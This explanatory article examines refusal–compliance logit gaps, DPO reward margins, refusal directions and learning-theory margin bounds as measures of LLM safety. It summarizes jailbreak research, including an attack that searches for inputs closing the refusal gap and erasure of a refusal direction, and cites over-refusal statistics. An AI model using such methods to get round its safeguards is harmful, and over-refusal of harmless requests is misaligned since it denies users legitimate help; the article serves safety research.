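# Safety alignment as a decision margin: how far a language model is from complying with harmful requests, and whether training widens the distance

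## What are a logit gap and a margin?

A safety margin measures how strongly a language model favours refusing a harmful request over complying with it. A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece, and a chat assistant is one that has been trained further to answer questions and decline some of them. Companies often place filters around an assistant, but when the model itself refuses, it generates the refusal like any other answer, by giving words of refusal a higher score than words of compliance at the start of the reply. Some researchers treat the difference between these scores as a margin, a term borrowed from classical machine learning, where a classifier with a wide margin keeps its decision when the input changes a little.

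### Scores, probabilities and words

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the reply, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The small Chinese-English model in *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a vocabulary of 65,029 tokens, which is compact by current standards. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so token i with logit uᵢ gets the probability exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

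Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same number to all four logits would not change these probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Raising e to the difference between two logits gives the ratio of their probabilities. The logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", and e^0.3 is about 1.35, so "all" is about 1.35 times as likely.

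The system then needs a rule for picking a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "that" would come up about 8 times in 100. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, so most systems sample. They usually also divide every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, which stretches or shrinks the differences between logits without changing their order. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 it falls to 0.27, close to an even split.

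A refusing token with the highest score is therefore certain to be chosen only under greedy decoding. Under plain sampling, its lead over a complying token determines the odds between them, and the complying token keeps some probability however far behind it is. The chosen token is then added to the text the model uses to score the next one.

### How models learn to refuse

Developers train a model in three stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a large collection of text, after which it can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then uses prompts paired with the responses developers want, and raises the probability of each token in those responses. For safety, the pairs include harmful requests with refusals. Finally, preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. In Jurafsky and Martin's example,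 the prompt asks how to embezzle money. The preferred answer says that this is a felony and declines, while the rejected answer begins to explain how.

*Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026), a paper on a new training method, describes the two main forms of preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen earlier copy of itself, called the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and trains on the pairs directly.

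The effect of training a model on refusals depends on who wrote them. Li and colleagues trained a model with SFT and then DPO, and compared two sources of preferred answers to harmful requests. Refusals written by people had low probability under the fine-tuned model, and training towards them inflated the refusal rate and erased abilities the model had already learned. Training towards refusals that the model had been instructed to write in its own words didn't have these side effects.

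### Two ways to fail

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers usually measure how well jailbreaks work by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a given attack. Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which the model refuses a harmless request. Researchers measure it with sets of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, both of which Cherednichenko and Klypa use.

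Attack success rate and over-refusal rate should be read together, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but also refuses every harmless prompt. *How I Aligned Your Model*, a 2026 paper on multilingual safety training, reports that the same instruction tuning that lowers attack success also raises over-refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes harmful prompts and the prompts a trained model refuses as two regions, and training that enlarges the refusal region can extend it over harmless prompts. The difficult area is the border, where two prompts share a topic and differ only in what the user wants to do.

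Preference training has lowered over-refusal in some experiments and raised it in others. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, a model trained with SFT alone on the study's gold-standard data refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that, averaged over several families of open models, DPO made models much safer but also raised over-refusal. The different starting points may partly explain the conflicting results, since the Hausa model already refused far too much before DPO, whereas Cherednichenko and Klypa began with models fine-tuned on general instructions.

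The attack success rate also records only whether each completed reply complied, a limitation that Park, Park and colleagues (2026) take up in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 99.9% to opening with a refusal and another assigns 55%, and both always refuse after opening that way. Under greedy decoding, they get the same score on the same test, although the second came close to complying every time. A margin is meant to measure that closeness.

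### Functional and geometric margin

The simplest classifier with a margin is a straight line in a plane. For example, a classifier could give an input with coordinates x₁ and x₂ the score 3x₁ + 4x₂. A positive score means "refuse" and a negative one means "comply", so the boundary is the line where the score is zero. The input (2, 1) scores 3·2 + 4·1 = 10.

The distance from (2, 1) to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector (3, 4). That length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 10/5 = 2. We divide by the length because the shortest path to the boundary runs directly opposite to the weight vector, and each unit moved along it lowers the score by 5. Moving two units takes the input to (0.8, −0.6), where the score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Any other path is longer. For example, changing x₁ alone requires a move of about 3.3.

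Doubling the weights to (6, 8) doubles the score at (2, 1) to 20 and the length of the weight vector to 10, so the distance is still 2. The classifier makes the same decision on every input as before.

Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, a Stanford course text, call the score-based quantity the functional margin and the distance the geometric margin. For weights w, a constant b and a correct label y of +1 or −1, the functional margin is y(w·x + b), and the geometric margin is the same expression divided by the length of w. Both are positive when the decision is correct, and they are equal if w has length 1. Otherwise the functional margin is a poor measure of confidence, because scaling the weights can make it arbitrarily large. Ng and Ma define a classifier's margin on a whole data set as the smallest margin of any example in it, so one input close to the boundary is enough to make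 it small.

Halving a language model's temperature has the same effect as doubling the weights of the line. Suppose the leading refusal token has a logit 4 points above the leading compliance token, which makes refusal about 55 times as likely. Halving the temperature doubles the gap to 8 points and raises the odds to nearly 3,000 to 1, so sampled replies open with compliance far less often. The greedy reply to every prompt stays the same, however, so any rewording that flipped it before still flips it.

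### Three quantities that safety papers call a margin

The refusal–compliance gap is the score of refusal tokens minus the score of compliance tokens at a given point in the answer, so it is positive when the refusal tokens score higher. Park and colleagues reverse the sign. They average the ten highest logits in a list of tokens typical of compliance, do the same for a list typical of refusal, and subtract the refusal average from the compliance average. They do this before the reply starts and again at every token of the reply. The gap is a functional margin, measured in units of score, and it has the weakness that Ng and Ma describe. Park and colleagues note that the same raw value does not mean the same thing on Qwen as on Llama, two families of open models, and they rescale the values against reference prompts before comparing models.

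Preference training has its own margin, which measures change from a reference model. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives the usual definition of the implicit reward in DPO: β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the whole answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, and β is a constant that the developers choose. The reward margin is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one. Some methods subtract a fixed target from this margin in the training objective, as *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) explains, so that the margin has to be larger before training pushes less strongly to widen it.

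A reward margin measures only how far training has moved the model from its starting point, so it can be positive while the model still gives the harmful answer a higher probability than the refusal. Suppose the reference model assigns a refusal a log-probability of −20 and a compliant answer −10, and training moves these to −15 and −12. The refusal has gained 5 and the compliant answer has lost 2, so with β = 0.1, the value Li and colleagues used, the reward margin is 0.1 · (5 + 2) = 0.7. The compliant answer is still about 20 times as likely as the refusal, because their log-probabilities differ by 3 and e³ is about 20.

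Other papers use "margin" to mean a distance. This can be how much a prompt would have to change to turn a refusal into compliance, or a distance among the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It took the hidden states of one such model, Qwen3-32B, on safety-related prompts and on reasoning problems, projected them onto a few main directions, and fitted a straight boundary between the two groups. Its "safety margin" is the distance from the centre of the safety group to that boundary.

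Attack success fell more under the training methods that increased the distance more, but the comparison covers only three methods. Two versions of the team's own method increased the distance by 4.985 and 3.961, and average attack success over five safety tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1% and 9.9% respectively. An older method, SafeChain, increased the distance by only 0.378 and left attack success at 38.8%. The boundary separates safety prompts from mathematical reasoning problems, not refusals from compliance, so a prompt could move further from the reasoning problems without moving any further from a harmful answer. The team also measured the distance from the centre of a group, whereas the margin of a data set in Ng and Ma's sense depends on the example closest to the boundary.

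Nearness to a boundary can also mean a difference in scores rather than a distance. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures a prompt's margin as the absolute difference between a classifier's score and its decision threshold. Harmless prompts that the model began to refuse after the paper's safety intervention had smaller margins than those it continued to answer. This links small margins to mistaken refusals, but the margins only rank prompts for one classifier and don't show how much a prompt would have to change to cross the threshold.

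A user might overturn a refusal by rewording the request, sampling responses until one complies, or getting the model to change course after a first word that signals refusal. A meaningful margin would predict how hard at least one of these is. Does the refusal–compliance gap, the reward margin, or a distance in input or hidden-state space do this?

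## How is the refusal–compliance gap measured, and what does it predict?

Researchers can measure the refusal–compliance gap with a single forward pass over a prompt, before the model generates any text. The simplest method subtracts the highest logit among a list of compliance tokens from the highest logit among a list of refusal tokens.

In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) measured the gap at the first token of the reply, between refusal words such as "Sorry", "No" and "cannot" and compliance words such as "Certainly" and "Here's". They used 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard test collection, and compared three small open models before and after alignment (supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF). Both versions of each model received the prompts in the same chat format.

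| Model | Median gap before alignment | Median gap after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 |
| gemma-2-2b | +2.4 | +14.8 |

Alignment raised the gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of the prompts, depending on the model. After alignment, 92.1% to 98.8% of first tokens came from a list of refusal tokens that Li and Liu had fixed before counting. At Qwen's median prompt, the leading compliance token was about 45 times as likely as the leading refusal token before alignment, and less than a quarter as likely afterward. In the aligned Llama model, a gap of 12.7 makes the leading refusal token more than 300,000 times as likely as the leading compliance token.

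Llama and Gemma already leaned towards refusal at the median prompt before alignment, and training widened the gap. Only Qwen went from leaning towards compliance to leaning towards refusal. The comparison covers alignment as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of preference training and supervised fine-tuning. Logits also have no fixed scale, so part of the increase could come from training making all of them larger.

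### Which words count

The choice of words matters because many refusals open with a common word such as "I". *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to a harmful request. Replies to harmless requests open in many ways, and the most likely first token, "Here", averages only 0.26. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), all 300 refusals by Qwen2.5-Omni open with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers begins with "I". In these refusals "sorry" comes after "I'm", so a list of only "Sorry" and "cannot" would miss their first token.

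"I" isn't specific to safety, though, because a model can also open with it when it doesn't know the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on events after its training data ended. Of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it declined 97.5% and gave a wrong answer to the rest.

Openings typical of compliance are harder to list. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) collected free-form answers to questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. When Llama-3.1-8B didn't refuse, its most common first tokens were "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%). The compliance lists in the audio study and *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) include "To" but omit "The", which makes the gap look wider than it is for questions like these. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* does add a useful control: it repeats the measurement with 16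 substitute vocabularies of the same size to check that the refusal words stand out.

A similar problem arose earlier with multiple-choice surveys, where researchers often took the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this letter often differed from the answer the model wrote out, and that refusals were a major cause. Llama2-7b-Chat refused 51.4% of the questions under some instructions, and comparing only the option letters would miss those refusals.

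### From a list to a score

Researchers also combine the logits on a list in different ways. The audio study and *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* both use a log-sum-exp, which adds up the exponentials of the logits on each list and takes the logarithm of each sum:

gap = log Σ exp(uᵢ) over refusal tokens − log Σ exp(uⱼ) over compliance tokens

Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, so the log-sum-exp gap is the logarithm of the odds that the next token comes from the refusal list rather than the compliance list. Suppose the refusal list has two tokens and the compliance list has one, all with a logit of 3. The next token is then twice as likely to come from the refusal list as from the compliance list. The log-sum-exp gap is log 2, or about 0.69, while comparing only the highest logit in each list gives a gap of 0.

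Park and colleagues use the average of the ten highest logits, which can give the gap the wrong sign. For example, if one refusal token has a logit of 20, the other nine have 0, and ten compliance tokens all have 5, then the refusal average is 2 and the compliance average is 5. Compliance appears to lead by 3 points, but the single refusal token is more than 300,000 times as likely as the ten compliance tokens together.

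The results suggest that jailbreaks can fail even when the score favours compliance. Under one kind of attack, Llama's score before the reply favoured compliance by 1.45 points on average, yet only 5% of the attacks succeeded. Across all the models and attacks, the score averaged over the reply favoured compliance in 49.7% of failed jailbreaks. A score of zero is therefore not the point where the model switches from refusing to complying.

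Another option is to score a whole opening phrase. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B begins with "I can't", which covers about 88% of the refusals in its set of 11,000 prompts. This score predicts refusal with an AUC of 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, so even on ordinary prompts the score is only a moderate predictor of refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed set of refusal phrases, which needs no compliance list but misses refusals worded any other way.

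### Following the gap through a reply

Park and colleagues developed Temporal Logit Observability, a method that tracks the gap as the model generates its reply. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against three kinds of jailbreak, using 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and jailbreak. Llama Guard, a separate judging model, marked 285 of the 720 replies as successful jailbreaks.

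The crossing time is the first token of the reply at which the score is negative, meaning that it favours refusal. This typically happens early in failed jailbreaks and late or never in successful ones. In 40.0% of failed jailbreaks and 7.7% of successful ones, the score favoured compliance before the reply but refusal on average during it.

The table gives the AUC for telling successful jailbreaks from failed ones, first over all 720 replies and then as an average of the AUCs for the 12 combinations of model and attack.

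| Measurement | All replies together | Average over 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the reply | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Mean score over the first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Mean score over the whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 |

The first five tokens help predict the outcome, but by then the reply may already read "I'm sorry, but", which makes the refusal obvious. The crossing time predicts slightly better overall, but it can come after the fifth token, so it doesn't always give an early prediction. Neither predicts much better than a baseline that uses refusal keywords. The 95% confidence intervals for the crossing time (0.750 to 0.816) and the keywords (0.715 to 0.780) overlap.

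In the second column, the crossing time does worse than the keywords. Some of its success over all the replies must therefore come from differences between models and attacks, rather than from telling apart two replies by the same model to the same kind of attack. Results also vary widely. For one kind of attack, the crossing time had an AUC of 0.987 on Llama, though only five of those attacks succeeded, and 0.519 on Qwen, which is close to guessing.

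Subtracting one list's logits from the other's improves prediction. The two lists' average logits rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.979. In a test on 11 of the 12 combinations, the difference, averaged over the reply, had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal list alone and 0.518 for the compliance list alone.

### Comparing one model with another

To compare models, Park and colleagues place the successful attacks on a scale between two reference points. One is the average score for all harmful requests under the attack. The other is the average for harmless requests in the same wrapper, meaning the text that the attack puts around a request. The relative position is

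(average for successful attacks − average for harmful requests) / (average for harmless requests − average for harmful requests)

A relative position of 0 means that successful attacks score the same as the average harmful request, and 1 means that they score the same as the average harmless one. Under one attack on Llama, harmful requests averaged 4.43 before the reply and harmless ones 6.50. Successful attacks had a relative position of 0.35, closer to the harmful average.

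Each model and attack has two such positions, one for the score before the reply and one for the average score during it. The attack that succeeded 55.0% of the time on Llama succeeded 58.3% of the time on Qwen, but its positions were 0.35 before the reply and 0.84 during it on Llama, compared with 0.14 and 0.31 on Qwen. The successful attacks therefore looked much more like harmless requests in Llama than in Qwen, especially once the reply had begun.

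However, the average for harmful requests includes the successful attacks. If a share s of attacks succeeds, the numerator equals (1 − s) times the difference between successful and failed attacks. At a success rate of 80%, the numerator is a fifth of that difference, so a position near zero can mean that the attack usually works. The denominator can also be tiny (it was 0.06 for Mistral under one attack), which makes the result very sensitive to noise. The scale describes how a group of attacks succeeded, but it can't show which of two models has the wider safety margin.

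### Reading refusal from hidden states

Refusal is also linked to a direction in a model's hidden states. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the hidden states over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector r points from harmless towards harmful requests. They computed one for each layer at several token positions after the instruction, and kept the one that best controlled refusal in tests on further prompts. In 13 open chat models, adding this refusal direction to the hidden states made the model refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga, and erasing it reduced refusals of harmful ones.

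Projecting a hidden state h onto the refusal direction r, by computing h·r / ‖r‖, gives a single number for how far the state lies towards refusal. The logit gap between two tokens is also a projection, onto a direction fixed by those tokens, because the network computes its logits from the last hidden state with a linear map (leaving aside a normalization step). With the refusal direction, researchers can also look at earlier layers, and they don't need to choose any tokens.

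Park and colleagues compared the logit score with the projection of hidden states from halfway through the network, over the start of each reply. The two measures agreed well on Llama, with correlations of about 0.70 to 0.79 in the expected direction. Agreement was weaker on Mistral and Gemma, and on Qwen the correlation had the wrong sign for two of the three attacks. The projection also better predicted whether a jailbreak had succeeded. Measured during the whole reply, it had an average AUC of 0.826 across the four models, against 0.744 for the logit score. The difference was largest on Qwen, at 0.728 against 0.551, so the logit score's fixed word lists seem to miss something about refusal in that model.

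In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use refusal directions to rate whole models instead of single replies. Their Refusal Alignment Score is meant for variants of a known model, such as versions that users have fine-tuned. They compute a reference refusal direction at each layer of the official aligned release. Then they run harmful requests and jailbreaks through the variant and measure the cosine between its hidden states and those directions. The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, so scaling up the hidden states doesn't change it, whereas scaling up the logits changes the refusal–compliance gap.

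The final score depends on d, the drop in average cosine relative to the reference, rescaled using other variants whose compliance rates are already known:

RAS = 100 / (1 + exp(5(d − 0.75)))

Across 18 variants of Llama, Gemma and Qwen not used for calibration, the score had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that a variant didn't comply with, and it ranked 83.0% of pairs of variants correctly. This is strong evidence that weakened refusal shows up in the hidden states, at least when fine-tuning has changed a model substantially. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the behavioural test used direct harmful requests.

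The cosine and the compliance rate were also clearly mismatched in some cases. A variant of Gemma trained on another model's reasoning had a lower cosine than the official release on harmful requests (−0.026 against 0.037), but complied with only 7.6% of them, against 23.0% for the release. Every reference model has d = 0 and so scores 97.7 out of 100, however often it complies, so Huang and colleagues warn against reading the score as a probability of safety. They also do not assume that their direction isolates refusal, since harmful and harmless prompts also differ in whether the model recognizes harm.

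### Who can measure it, and how to validate it

Computing the gap requires the logit of every token on both lists, but companies that offer models through an API may reveal only the few most likely tokens at each step. Park and colleagues simulated this limit on Llama by keeping only the top 20 logits. Only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens were still visible, and the resulting score had little or no correlation with the full score (−0.12 to −0.01). Even with the top 200 logits, the correlation was at most 0.47. For now, most evidence on the gap comes from open models, and those in the two main studies have at most 9 billion parameters.

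Tokenizers also split words differently. Park and colleagues used 47 words and phrases, which become 74 to 102 distinct tokens depending on the model. They count each piece of a phrase such as "Step 1" separately, so a digit can count as a sign of compliance. Changing the word list barely affected the AUC in a test on Llama, where even a list of five entries worked, but that test had only 60 prompts and few successful attacks.

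Attacks and defences built on the gap can't easily validate it. Li and Liu's paper is mostly about an attack that searches for inputs that close the gap. If those inputs produce compliance, the gap has some connection to behaviour. But the search picks inputs for their effect on the gap, so its success doesn't show that a prompt with a wide gap would resist a jailbreak found in some other way. The audio study notes that control over the logits doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour, and it treats its first-token gap as a proxy and reports the model's full replies separately.

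Park and colleagues' defence also isn't independent evidence for the measure because, as they acknowledge, its rule is built from the crossing time. If refusal hasn't overtaken compliance within five tokens, the defence stops the model and substitutes a standard refusal. This reduced attack success from 39.6% to 13.1% and never stopped a plain harmless request, but it stopped 46.0% of harmless requests in an attack wrapper.

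A better test would measure the gap on plain harmful requests, attack them with a method that doesn't use the gap, and check whether the model complies first with the requests that had small gaps. The closest result here is the AUC of 0.680 for the score before the reply, but the prompts behind it already contain the attack. It therefore doesn't show that a wide gap on the original request makes an attack less likely to succeed.

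### Replies that are neither refusal nor compliance

All these tests also need someone to decide which replies count as successful jailbreaks. In Park and colleagues' study, two authors labelled 240 replies by hand and, after settling their disagreements, classed 108 as "ambiguous or partial". They had deliberately picked many hard cases, so the true share is probably lower, but a gap between two lists cannot represent such replies.

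*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. A detailed but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, while a safe general answer with h = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.7. Training therefore favours the general answer over the refusal and does not reward a wider gap between "Sorry" and "Sure".

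A model with a smaller gap between refusal and compliance at the first word could still be safer. GPT-5 gave safe replies 9 percentage points more often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose (dual-use requests). The two models differ in other ways, but dual-use safety also improved in a controlled experiment that changed only the safety training.

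The opening words of a single reply can also be misleading. When asked for technical details about igniting pyrotechnics, GPT-5 began with "Sorry", declined to give the specifications, and then pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist. Judged by its first token, this reply is a refusal, although much of it is help. A safe general answer that opened with "Here" would count as compliance. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 also generate their reasoning before the answer, so the first token they generate isn't part of the answer.

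Some work in this direction still relies on refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests the model refuses and those it answers, and tries only to make the refusals more constructive. The gap would remain meaningful for such a model, since the opening of a response would still show whether the model is refusing or answering.

Partial answers are common in recent models. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models and had other models grade the replies. Of the replies, 52.8% complied fully, 29.1% refused directly, and 15.8% helped but held something back. A gap measured from a model's logits would not reflect protections outside the model. In a separate test in the same study, with 15 requests that a model should refuse, all the refusals from Anthropic's models came from a content filter in the company's systems.

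Partial help can also be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on dual-use requests. The models very rarely refused. They answered directly in 21.6% of cases, gave a high-level answer in 22.0%, and turned the request into a safer task in 54.2%. An automated grader rated 52.1% of the direct answers unsafe, along with 58.1% of the high-level answers and 18.7% of the replies that changed the task. The grader was less accurate on dual-use requests than on others, so the small difference between direct and high-level answers may not be real. Even so, a high-level answer can contain dangerous information, which may appear many sentences after the words that the gap compares.

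## Is the gap a margin in the sense of learning theory?

In learning theory, if a classifier classifies most of its training examples correctly by a wide margin, a theorem limits its error rate on new examples from the same source. Like this margin, the refusal–compliance gap is a difference between scores, but the theorem has further conditions on the decision, the scale of the scores and the origin of the inputs.

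### The bound for linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x and decides by its sign. Its functional margin on an example with the correct label y (+1 or −1) is y(w·x). Suppose that the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, that no input is longer than R, and that the weight vector w is no longer than Λ. Choose a margin threshold γ above zero and a small failure probability δ in advance. Mohri, in *Support Vector Machines*, a set of university lecture slides, proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, all such classifiers satisfy

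true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2RΛ/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The true error is the probability of a wrong decision on a new example from the same distribution. The term with R and Λ measures how complex the set of possible classifiers is, and the term with δ allows for an unlucky sample.

With R = 10, Λ = 1, γ = 1 and n = 10,000, the complexity term is 2·10·1/(1·100) = 0.2. At δ = 0.05, the confidence term adds 0.04. If 3% of the training examples have a margin below 1, the true error is at most 27%. A higher threshold γ would shrink the complexity term, but more training examples would fall below the threshold.

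Doubling the weights doubles every margin, so the 3% of examples that had margins below 1 now have margins below 2. With Λ = 2 and γ = 2, the complexity term is 2·10·2/(2·100), which is still 0.2. Doubling γ but leaving Λ at 1 would give 0.1, an apparent improvement even though the classifier makes exactly the same decisions.

The number of input dimensions doesn't appear in the bound. Mohri contrasts this with an older bound that depends on it and gives no information once there are as many dimensions as examples.

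### Why a wide margin helps

The proof replaces the count of errors with a ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ, and stays at 0 for wider margins. The true error is at most the average ramp loss on new examples, and the average ramp loss in training is at most the share of training examples with margins below γ. The rest of the proof bounds the difference between the two averages.

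That difference depends on how well the classifiers can fit noise. To measure this, we give each training example a random sign by coin flip and find the weight vector w whose scores best match the signs. The quality of the best match, averaged over the random signs, is the Rademacher complexity. For linear classifiers, the best w points along the sum of the signed inputs. Inputs with random signs mostly cancel, so this sum typically has length at most R√n, whereas n inputs pointing the same way could reach Rn. Multiplying by Λ and dividing by n gives RΛ/√n.

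The ramp has a slope of 1/γ, so a change in the score changes the loss by at most 1/γ times as much. The complexity of the losses is therefore at most RΛ/(γ√n). The bound in a standard theorem includes twice this figure plus the confidence term. A wide margin helps because it makes the ramp gentle, so a classifier gains little by fitting noise.

Worrell points out in *Margin Theory* that the probability statement only makes sense if Λ is fixed before anyone draws the sample, so Λ can't be the length of the weights after training. Worrell instead proves the bound for Λ = 2, 4, 8 and so on at the same time, dividing the failure probability among them, and then uses the smallest value that is at least the length of the trained weights. This at most doubles the complexity term and adds a small logarithmic one.

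For linear classifiers, the theory is now nearly complete. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) proved the first bound with the best possible dependence, up to a constant factor, on the margin threshold, the share of training examples below it, the sample size and the failure probability. When no training example falls below the threshold and the weights have length 1, the bound's complexity term is proportional to ln(ek)/k, where k = (γ/R)²n. In the example above, k is 100, which gives 0.056 times an unspecified constant. Grønlund and colleagues had proved a matching lower bound in 2020, showing that the error is about this large for some distributions, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on γ/R.

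### From linear classifiers to deep networks

A deep network has many weight matrices, so Λ needs a replacement. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) uses a quantity called spectral complexity. Its main part is the product of the matrices' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product limits how fast the output can change with the input, so it can also help convert a margin into a distance. The rest is a correction factor that grows as the matrices move away from reference matrices chosen in advance.

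The margin here is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If all inputs have length R, the complexity term is R × (spectral complexity)/(γ√n), up to constant and logarithmic factors. This has the same form as the linear bound, with spectral complexity in place of Λ.

Bartlett and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. A network can memorize random labels, but what it learns from them doesn't help it classify new images. The raw margins of the two networks looked similar, but when the researchers divided them by spectral complexity and input size, the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller margins. The weights also kept growing during training while the normalized margins stabilized. A raw gap that widens during training may therefore reflect only larger weights.

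*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that a margin bound would be false without normalization, because rescaling the weights can inflate the margins. In a five-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight matrix multiplies all the scores by 2⁵ = 32 and changes no decision. The product of the matrices' spectral norms also grows 32-fold, so the normalized margin, which is divided by that product, stays the same.

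Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, tested whether margins predict the difference between a network's training accuracy and its test accuracy. They estimated each training example's distance from the decision boundary by taking the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, then dividing by the rate at which that difference can change. They measured these distances at the input and at three hidden layers, divided each by the spread of the data at that layer, and summarized each layer with five statistics. A linear regression on the logarithms of these 20 numbers then predicted the difference in accuracy.

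The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation the regression explains, with a penalty for the number of predictors.

| Predictor | 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 residual networks, CIFAR-10 | 324 residual networks, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized distances, four layers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Distances without normalization, four layers | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
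| Normalized distances, best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Output margins normalized by spectral complexity | 0.73 | not tested | not tested |

Margins track generalization in these networks, but the output margin alone predicts it less well than distances measured at several layers. The refusal–compliance gap is also measured only at the output. The distances also predict well without further normalization, but this gives little support for using raw gaps, because Jiang and colleagues had already divided the distances by the rate of change.

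### When the bounds are too large to use

A bound is vacuous when it caps the error rate at 100% or more. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that margin bounds can also get worse as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as about n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data cut it by a factor of 2.7. The same increase in data raised the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by a factor of at least 4.8, because the weights had grown. The problem was less severe when the networks trained on larger batches.

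Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, which the linear proof above also uses. This approach bounds the difference between training and test error for every classifier in a set at once. They constructed cases in which training finds only classifiers with a test error of at most some small ε, yet any two-sided bound of this kind is at least 1 − ε, even when the set contains only those classifiers. Their result shows that a network can be accurate on new examples even when no useful bound of this kind exists. It leaves open whether such bounds could work for networks trained with explicit penalties on large weights.

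Newer work extends the theory to Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Earlier margin-style bounds for Transformers contain a factor C^L, where L is the number of layers and C depends on the spectral norms. With C = 2 and 32 layers, this factor exceeds four billion. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) reduces or removes it by measuring how much each weight matrix stretches space in different directions. Versions of this measure range from the matrix's rank to its overall size, and one can choose the most favourable version for each matrix after training. On a family of small BERT language models, the resulting complexity grew more slowly with depth and width than an earlier measure.

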